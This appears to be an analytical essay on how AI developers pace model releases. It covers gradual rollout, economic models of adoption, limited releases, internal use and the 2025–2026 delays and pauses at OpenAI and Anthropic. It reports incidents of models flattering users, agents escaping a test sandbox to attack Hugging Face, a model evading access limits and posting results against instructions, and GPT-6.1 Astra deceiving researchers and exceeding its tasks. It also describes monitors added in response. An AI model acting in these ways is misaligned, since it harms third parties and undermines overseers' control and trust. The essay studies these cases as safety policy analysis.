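Gradual rollout limits how many people a bad update reaches. If OpenAI had given HH to 1% of ChatGPT's users for the first few days, about 5 million people a week would have used it instead of 500 million. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and released it because those users liked it, so a gradual rollout also needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased.

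Automatic rollback has the same weakness. Judging by the live comparison, a rule that withdrew an update when ratings fell would probably have kept HH. The company also needs a safe version to return to, and GG was a poor choice. Even when a company quickly decides to withdraw a model, doing so can take time, as OpenAI's 24-hour rollback shows.

Developers can also limit which signals they use in training. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, so the chatbot can't make up for a useless answer with a cheerful goodbye. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing preference data so it doesn't reward agreement when users most need correcting.

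OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might not help if the company measures satisfaction by whether people come back, since HH did well on that measure. At Meta, new users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay.

Updating a model less often would let a company test each version for longer, but it would delay the benefits of user feedback. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a model trained on reactions to an older version is more likely to overdo a behaviour that used to earn rewards. To avoid this, the company could keep training in short cycles on feedback from a small group of volunteers and give everyone else only the versions that had passed longer tests.

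### When an update counts as a new model

Existing rules leave developers a lot of room to decide which updates need full testing. OpenAI said in 2025 that it published system cards for "big new launches" and tested for the most severe dangers when a model might be at the frontier. Its April 2025 safety framework also covers incremental updates, but only those with unexpectedly large gains in capability. An update that made ChatGPT more flattering without making it much more capable would not meet that condition.

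California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define how large a modification must be. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer's update to its own model doesn't automatically count as a new model, but the developer's duties continue to apply after the update.

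If regulators assess each update separately, they could miss a large change made in many small steps. They could instead require new tests once a model differs enough from the last version that was fully tested, though they would have to specify which differences count. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. A company that made the same promise and updated its model every five hours would have to give that approval about 34 times a week.

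## Learning from release, limited release and internal use

OpenAI realised how much its April 2025 update flattered people only after releasing it to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. This is a reason to test more carefully, but it also illustrates the best argument for early release, which is that some problems appear only when people use a model for their own purposes. If so, a month of real use may sometimes improve safety more than another month of testing, and a developer could be right to release early for reasons unrelated to revenue.

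### The case for releasing early

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, it gave two main reasons for this. The first was that the public and governments need time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it, and can do so more safely while the stakes are fairly low. The second was that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI wanted to learn from weaker models and have fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". A developer that skipped the weaker models would encounter all the unforeseen problems at once, in its most powerful model.

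GPT-3 supports the argument that release can reveal risks a developer did not foresee. OpenAI had prepared mainly for expected risks such as political disinformation. After it began giving customers access in June 2020, it caught hundreds of people and groups misusing its models. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), some of this misuse took forms the company had not anticipated or had expected to be rare, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

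Real use also showed that one safeguard had the wrong target. OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long articles, but a trial with longer answers showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. Still, OpenAI might have uncovered some of these problems before release by testing for longer and, for instance, hiring people who knew how spammers work.

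OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example, a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions on what it could reach, in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

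This is good evidence for learning from use, but the users were OpenAI's own staff, so it doesn't show that the public needed the model sooner. It also partly supports better testing, because OpenAI's earlier tests suited models that worked for shorter periods.

The argument about society's need to adapt is harder to check. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to the car, which brought broad benefits because societies adopted seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests. Most of those protections came decades after the car. If adaptation takes that long, a few extra weeks of testing before each release would hardly slow it.

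The argument for iterative deployment also supports small releases more than fast ones. A developer could release many small improvements and still test each one properly. But it loses much of the benefit of iterating if it releases each improvement before it has had time to study how people use the last one.

### When learning from release is safe

A developer can safely learn from its mistakes in public if the harm starts small and the developer can see and reverse it. GPT-3 came close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI began with a private trial, ran the model on its own service where it could see what customers did with it, and could stop people who misused it. The GPT-4o update met the conditions less well. OpenAI noticed the flattery and reversed the update within days, but the harm did not start small.

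Some harms are hard to see even with many users. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email won't know which model wrote it, if any did. Users who enjoy flattery don't report it. In both cases, the developer may see satisfied customers while the harm continues.

Limited release is a poor way to test for harms that are very rare and very large. Suppose one person in 10 million would use a model to help make a biological weapon. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person. The developer would learn almost nothing about this danger from a trial that went well, and a trial that did include such a person could cause the disaster it was meant to help prevent. Choosing trusted users makes the trial safer but even less informative about this danger. Developers therefore have to rely on testing before release to find out whether a model can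 help make weapons, and they can't make up for a short test by watching their customers.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the protection that learning from release depends on. The developer can't see how people use their copies or take those copies back, and others can train the safeguards away.

OpenAI accepts some of these limits. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, says that anyone sharing the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person could modify them. It also says OpenAI expects that some future models might be too risky for general release. In that case, the company might give access only to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed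 while keeping the AI itself private. Neither text says how OpenAI would recognise when to make these changes.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the 2025 text subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such a rule would make a model easier to release after a short test, because a team with three days is less likely to find proof of danger than a team with three months.

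### What economists disagree about

Economists have studied whether society should adopt a possibly dangerous technology quickly or slowly, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. It may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some industries won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If *μ* is the chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at rate *λ* a year, then after *t* years without one

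*μ*(*t*) / (1 − *μ*(*t*)) = e<sup>−*λt*</sup> × *μ*(0) / (1 − *μ*(0))

For example, if the chance starts at 10% and *λ* = 0.5, it falls to 6.3% after one year and 0.9% after five. Society does best to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as it becomes more confident. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly when the possible damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a short delay matters less. In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first, since AI-made disinformation could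 be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology. They assume this for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and examines what happens if people can discover the harm only by using AI.

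His model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The chance that AI is harmful is *μ*. If it is, the chance that the first period reveals this equals the extent of use, from 0 for no use to 1 for full use. Let *δ* be the weight society gives to the second period. If society can stop using AI after discovering harm, full use in the first period is worth

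*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

The last term is the value of continuing if the first period revealed no harm. Full use is therefore worthwhile if *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). Gans's draft has a minus sign in this denominator, but the plus sign follows from the payoff above.

The table applies his assumptions to invented numbers (*b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9). Each figure is the best extent of use in the first period. The last column replaces learning from use with lab learning, and assumes that waiting has a 50% chance of revealing any harm.

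| Chance that AI is harmful | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If there were nothing to learn, society would use AI only when the chance of harm was below 25%. At a 28% chance of harm, the first-period loss is worth accepting because people learn from using AI. At a 20% chance, when nobody can reverse the decision, society should use AI widely if people learn from use and wait if they learn from waiting.

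Each assumption is right for some dangers. A developer can find out in private whether a model can break into a browser, but it needs a range of real users to learn what spammers will try. Unlike learning in either model, testing takes work as well as time, so a company that postpones a release by a month without running more tests learns little. Gans discusses policies to ensure that the necessary learning takes place during a delay.

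In his Project Syndicate article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends more small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than a pause. Yet in his model, a partial trial is best only when the decision to use AI is irreversible. If people can reverse it, the model supports either full use at once or none at all.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies trial releases. In the paper, a developer can first sell its model to a limited number of users, then release it to everyone or withdraw it. A larger trial is more likely to produce information about harm. The trial is valuable when the harm is uncertain and the release is reversible. If the first release is irreversible, a trial can't inform a later decision, and a regulator can only allow or forbid the model.

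The developer in this model runs too large a trial, or skips the trial and releases to everyone, for two reasons. It bears only a small part of the harm, and it is more optimistic than the rest of society. Let Λ be the expected later gain from the information divided by the immediate loss from adding one more trial user. Up to the size at which a trial is certain to be informative, the best number of trial users is proportional to

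Λ<sup>1/(1 − *α*)</sup>

where *α* measures how quickly the chance of learning rises with the size of the trial. If *α* is 0.5, a trial needs four times as many users to double that chance. A developer whose Λ is twice society's would then choose a trial four times as large as the best one for society. Making it pay for any harm afterwards wouldn't fully correct this, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a regulator that limits the trial and decides on wider release from the results.

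Their model includes only one developer, so no competitor can take its customers during a trial. The users in the model are all alike, so a trial with any group of them would reveal the same harms. Real developers often choose trial users because they differ from the public.

### Giving selected users access first

In a limited release, a developer gives a model to selected users first, and to the public later or never. The developer can charge the selected users and collect some usage data while it continues testing, so it loses less than it would by withholding the model completely.

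OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2 in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, so it first published only a smaller version, as The Decoder recounts. It then released larger versions, ending with the full model that November. OpenAI couldn't undo any of these releases because it had published the weights, but the gaps between them gave it time to look for misuse of a weaker model.

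In 2025, OpenAI described the GPT-2 decision as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected powerful AI to arrive suddenly. Brundage disagreed, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, in which the company learned in small steps and caution was part of the method. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because OpenAI had to decide before it knew that.

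In April 2026, Anthropic made a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected partners used the model to look for security flaws. According to Landolt and colleagues, UK AISI found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-stage network break-in from start to finish. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6.

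Guerreiro and colleagues present Project Glasswing as an example of what they call a trial release, which is meant to provide information about risks before wider use. It probably provided some, but a trial among defenders is a poor guide to what attackers would do with the same model. The 271 repairs are better evidence of another benefit, the time defenders had to act before attackers could use the model. A limited release can therefore be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from it.

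Two months later, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, which lasted only 13 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the limited release was the fastest path to a broad one (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Altman's reason suggests that OpenAI accepted a short limited release to avoid a longer delay. Thirteen days may be enough for experts to assess some of a model's abilities, but it is too short for most defenders to benefit from a head start. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, according to the industry figures that Landolt and colleagues use.

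### How long a head start should last

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues model a head start for defenders as a game. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders have the new model before attackers get it. It can instead release the model to both sides at once or to neither.

The attackers and defenders then compete over flaws in a piece of software. Each side attempts one action a week, and a better model makes most actions more likely to succeed. An attacker has to find the flaw and then build a way to exploit it. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out. Users then take nine weeks to install it. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Each week that an attacker can exploit a flaw, the damage is proportional to the share of users without the patch.

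The defender has more steps to complete, so giving both sides a better model can be bad for defenders. The table shows how long each side would take on average, calculated from the paper's success rates for Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6. It covers one flaw and leaves out attackers who study the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker ready to exploit the flaw | Defender sends out a patch |
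|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides Mythos Preview increases the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3, while giving it only to the defender lets the defender finish 1.5 weeks ahead. In the full game, giving both sides steadily better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, makes attacks about a quarter more frequent and leaves defenders hardly better off. Giving defenders the best head start with Mythos Preview makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate public release does.

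Landolt and colleagues checked whether the result depends on exact success rates. For each of four steps from one model to the next, they drew 150 sets of rates at random and solved the game again. Giving defenders a head start was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. The share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

That range is less certain than it sounds because the rates are estimates from a language model, GPT-5.1. It played five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. In each role, it received the same benchmark results and system cards and estimated how often an action would succeed in a week. Landolt and colleagues used the average as their best estimate and the differences between roles as their measure of uncertainty.

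Because GPT-5.1 plays all five roles, the five estimates are likely to share its mistakes. If it overestimates how well AI systems write patches, all five may be too high, and their agreement will make them seem more certain than they are. The draws also vary only the success rates, not how much the developer is assumed to lose by delaying, so they can't show how often a real company would choose to wait.

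The best length of a head start is much less certain than the case for having one. For Mythos Preview, the best length is about 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 with two, and real defenders have far more than two. But the case for a head start doesn't depend on GPT-5.1's estimates, because defenders benefit from getting a better tool first if they need more steps than attackers.

Competition is a more serious problem for the result, and Landolt and colleagues leave it for future work. A head start protects defenders only while attackers don't have an equally good model. In November 2026, OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's newest public model within eight days. If a rival released a similar model to the public two weeks into a 24-week head start, the remaining 22 weeks would protect defenders much less but would still cost the first developer sales. A developer that expects this has less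 reason to offer a long head start.

### Gaining from a model without releasing it

A developer can also use a new model internally. OpenAI's agents now do a good deal of its research, and the company reported that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams no longer hold office hours to help colleagues with technical problems because agents handle much of that work, according to Fortune (2026).

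These figures measure activity, and more experiments don't necessarily mean better research. Agents also did very little high-level planning, and when they succeeded at a task lasting four to eight hours, a person had usually stepped in at least once. But Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If they are right, a developer could get much of a model's value before any customer uses it.

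The benefits of internal use make it easier for a company to delay a model's public release for testing, but they also give it more reason to start using the model internally before testing is complete. In the earlier stopping example, a week's delay of the public release cost the developer $40 million, and testing stopped being worthwhile for the company at $50 million a week. Suppose internal use is worth another $20 million a week. If the developer must finish a test before its staff can start using the model, and this also postpones the public release, each week of testing costs $60 million. By the example's formula, the company would then do no testing before internal use.

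Hobbhahn of Apollo warns that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, and testing tied to release would come too late to prevent that harm. The attack on Hugging Face made this concern much less hypothetical, because it began in an internal evaluation.

Safeguards may also be weaker inside a company than in its products. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, where Chan said that models in internal use "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that developers had not always switched on their safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name one. OpenAI has acknowledged deliberately leaving its safeguards off in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has said that its models lacked the monitoring used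 on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems during tests.

Testers can have good reasons to switch safeguards off, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every hacking task. But the test environment then has to contain the model without those safeguards, and in these cases it didn't. Chan also suggested that the results developers publish before release may not represent how they had been using their models.

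Internal accidents can also be hard to reverse. In one of the failures that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model, the model posted its solution to a public machine-learning contest, despite instructions to share the results only with staff. OpenAI quickly closed the post and the harm was slight, but several contestants had already used the method in their own entries.

By late 2026, some staff at two leading developers doubted that their newest models could ever be safe enough to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the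 companies to stop training new models.

The sources spoke anonymously, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, they describe a problem that more testing time wouldn't fix. If researchers have no reliable way to control a model, another month of the same tests won't make it safe. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Under one proposal being discussed, companies would keep future frontier models internal and sell products based on the models' work. This resembles OpenAI's 2025 idea of releasing what an AI develops while keeping the AI private. Keeping models internal would stop the public from misusing them directly but would not protect anyone from a model that escapes its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility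 begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

A developer that keeps its models internal also loses much of what iterative deployment is supposed to provide. Staff can discover that an agent ignores its limits, but a few thousand engineers are unlikely to use it as spammers, teenagers or lonely people would. Outsiders would have less chance to adapt, because they would not know what the strongest models could do. If a developer kept its best models private for two years and then released one, the public would face two years of progress at once.

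## Company policies that depend on rivals, and releases delayed anyway

A company that delays a model for safety reasons, or keeps it internal, risks a rival releasing a similar one. Developers now state in their safety frameworks when a competitor's behaviour can change what they require of themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their work while competitors carried on, so the policies can be compared with a short record of what companies did.

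### What the frameworks promise if a rival doesn't wait

Under a clause dating from April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

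Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, and the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as the rival gets more reckless, because a second dangerous model adds less danger when one is already on the market. But the clause applies only if a rival has actually released a model, so a suspicion that a competitor is about to launch, like the one that hurried ChatGPT out in 2022, would not be enough.

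Anthropic's commitments about competitors are in an appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The appendix describes three situations. The table compares them with OpenAI's clause and adds the situation that matters most in a race.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Usual requirements |
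| All close rivals can show strong safety measures | Delays until its own are at least as good | Usual requirements |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Makes a serious effort to match it, but need not delay | Usual requirements |
| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay | May relax its requirements |

Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and it lists some safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do. But its promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The appendix therefore doesn't affect how long Anthropic tests an ordinary release.

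The conditions would also be hard to satisfy. Anthropic counts as being in the lead only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Its lead with Fable 5.2 in November 2026 lasted only about a week. The promise to match careful rivals requires strong evidence about every close competitor's safety measures, and companies seldom know how well their rivals have tested. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

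If neither company knows what its rivals are doing, OpenAI is still bound by its usual requirements, which stay in force unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic, however, is free to use its judgement, because its promises to delay take effect only when it has good evidence about its competitors.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them.

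OpenAI is also revising its framework, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026. The company said the revision would combine its safeguards for training and for release. It did not mention the clause about competitors.

### Why Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, regardless of what anyone else did. Its new policy, published on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

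Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not good evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

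The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness, whereas Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them and other companies to act. The third was that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements on its own. A report by the research organisation RAND described the level of security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

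All three rest on an argument about pausing alone. According to the policy, if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic says that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

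One objection is that Anthropic gave up the promise before it became hard to keep. Anthropic says it had put the safeguards required so far in place alone and at reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels where a pause might have hurt the company. Anthropic replies that it could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but that this would have defeated their purpose. That is a fair defence of its honesty, but the company could have kept the strict promise and accepted that it might have to stop.

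Another objection concerns marginal risk, the extra danger that one company's model adds to what others have already created. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and a criminal needs only one. A developer that withdraws its model alone prevents nothing, so each can conclude that its own release is harmless, even though withdrawing all five models would prevent the danger.

The policy has some safeguards against this reasoning. The chief executive and one designated officer normally make the final decision. But if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, must approve that decision. Anthropic must also explain how rivals' models affected its assessment, and it promises to admit when its own models pose a significant risk in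 absolute terms.

Conditional promises can also help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two developers, when the danger falls within a certain range, each will hold back if it expects the other to. A public promise to match careful rivals makes that expectation more reasonable, as long as developers can see whether their rivals are being careful.

The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always rewrite it. Under the current rules, the board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore loosen a requirement and release a model under the looser requirement on the same day.

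According to its change log, Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had made teams test more often but less thoroughly. Since February 2026 its fullest assessments, called Risk Reports, have been due every three to six months and are not tied to any release. Staff therefore don't have to finish a report before a launch, but its findings may come too late to delay one. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis for any public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors.

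### OpenAI's pauses from July to September 2026

In July 2026, agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on other work it considered riskier, and according to The Next Web, it was not monitoring the model that escaped.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let this work resume piece by piece. The two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

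Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the resulting slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

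OpenAI described its stricter conditions on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It required stronger isolation for any task in which a model runs its own code, and a new monitoring system for training and testing whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If that system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

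OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But in its own post, it named the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as the developments that had added urgency. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue at full speed.

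By 1 September OpenAI had test results to support a release. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In the test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI began the release two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days.

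Three weeks after that, on 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly over the summer while searching US government websites. In one case an agent found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. Within hours OpenAI stopped again, pausing training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again.

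On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly ready model due in October. The company expected it to work for longer without human help than GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

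Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of tests stopping a release. OpenAI's leaders gave up a planned launch because the company's researchers raised concerns about how the model behaved. Tests also led to Astra's delay in August, but OpenAI's framework already required extra safeguards for a model at the Critical level.

Some of OpenAI's other decisions that summer are harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported in August that in July the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

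### What the delays cost OpenAI

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first warned about its abilities. The warning delayed the release by roughly 27 days at most, since the company would have needed some of that time anyway. The earlier two-week training pause may have added to the delay.

It is less clear how much longer OpenAI's customers waited because GPT-6.1 was held back. Beaumont wrote that OpenAI was delaying the model, and Gangwar that OpenAI had cancelled it. Either way, GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 17 November. If GPT-6.1 was due in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra.

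Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates in the week GPT-6 Astra launched, according to Axios. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat Astra's record score on Epoch's index. OpenAI might have kept the record if it had released GPT-6.1 in October, but it soon roughly matched Fable 5.2 anyway.

There is no sign that customers lost interest during Astra's delay. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand after the release was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, to save computing capacity for existing ones. A company in that position loses less by waiting, because it could not have served all the extra customers.

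OpenAI's reported revenue is a poor guide to the cost of its pauses because the figures predate them. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the first. Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. OpenAI was therefore already behind Anthropic in revenue when it slowed down.

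Those figures allow a rough estimate of what a delay might cost. OpenAI was earning about $515 million a week, so the invented $40 million weekly cost of delay in the stopping example would be about 8% of its revenue. Growth of 18% a quarter is about 1.3% a week. If Astra's delay had stopped all of the company's growth for four weeks, revenue would have been about 5% lower than otherwise, a loss of roughly $26 million a week for as long as the gap lasted. The true effect was probably smaller, because the older models were still winning customers. It would be hard to detect in quarterly results.

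Pauses in training have a different drawback, which comes later. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the pause would affect releases further in the future, according to 刘. OpenAI has since said that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage (凤凰网, *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026). The company has some reason to stress this, because a pause is better evidence of good intentions the more it sets the company back.

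### Delays without an accident

Unlike the OpenAI pauses, some delays were not prompted by something going wrong. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. It said in 2023 that it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than release it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities by showing what the model could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

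Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 may have led to the most expensive delay of all, because a chatbot of that quality was then a new kind of product. Nobody can know how many of ChatGPT's users an earlier Claude would have won, since Anthropic was small and little known. The delay postponed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI had a similar product and did not wait.

In July 2025, a few days before the planned launch, OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it intended to publish. Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas (PhoneArena, *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*, 2025). It was the second postponement that summer, and OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Altman pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were public, and in economic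 theory waiting is most valuable when a decision cannot be reversed.

Anthropic's latest delay is to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no particular security incident prompted the decision.

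Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Like the compulsory waiting period annawang proposed, this rule covers internal use, which delaying a public release does not restrict.

Anthropic had been much less willing to slow down in August. When Amodei made his announcement, Fable 5.2 had been on sale for three weeks, and the postponement took no product off the market. It therefore cost almost nothing in immediate sales, though a later start could mean a later release in 2027.

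### Why these companies could afford to wait

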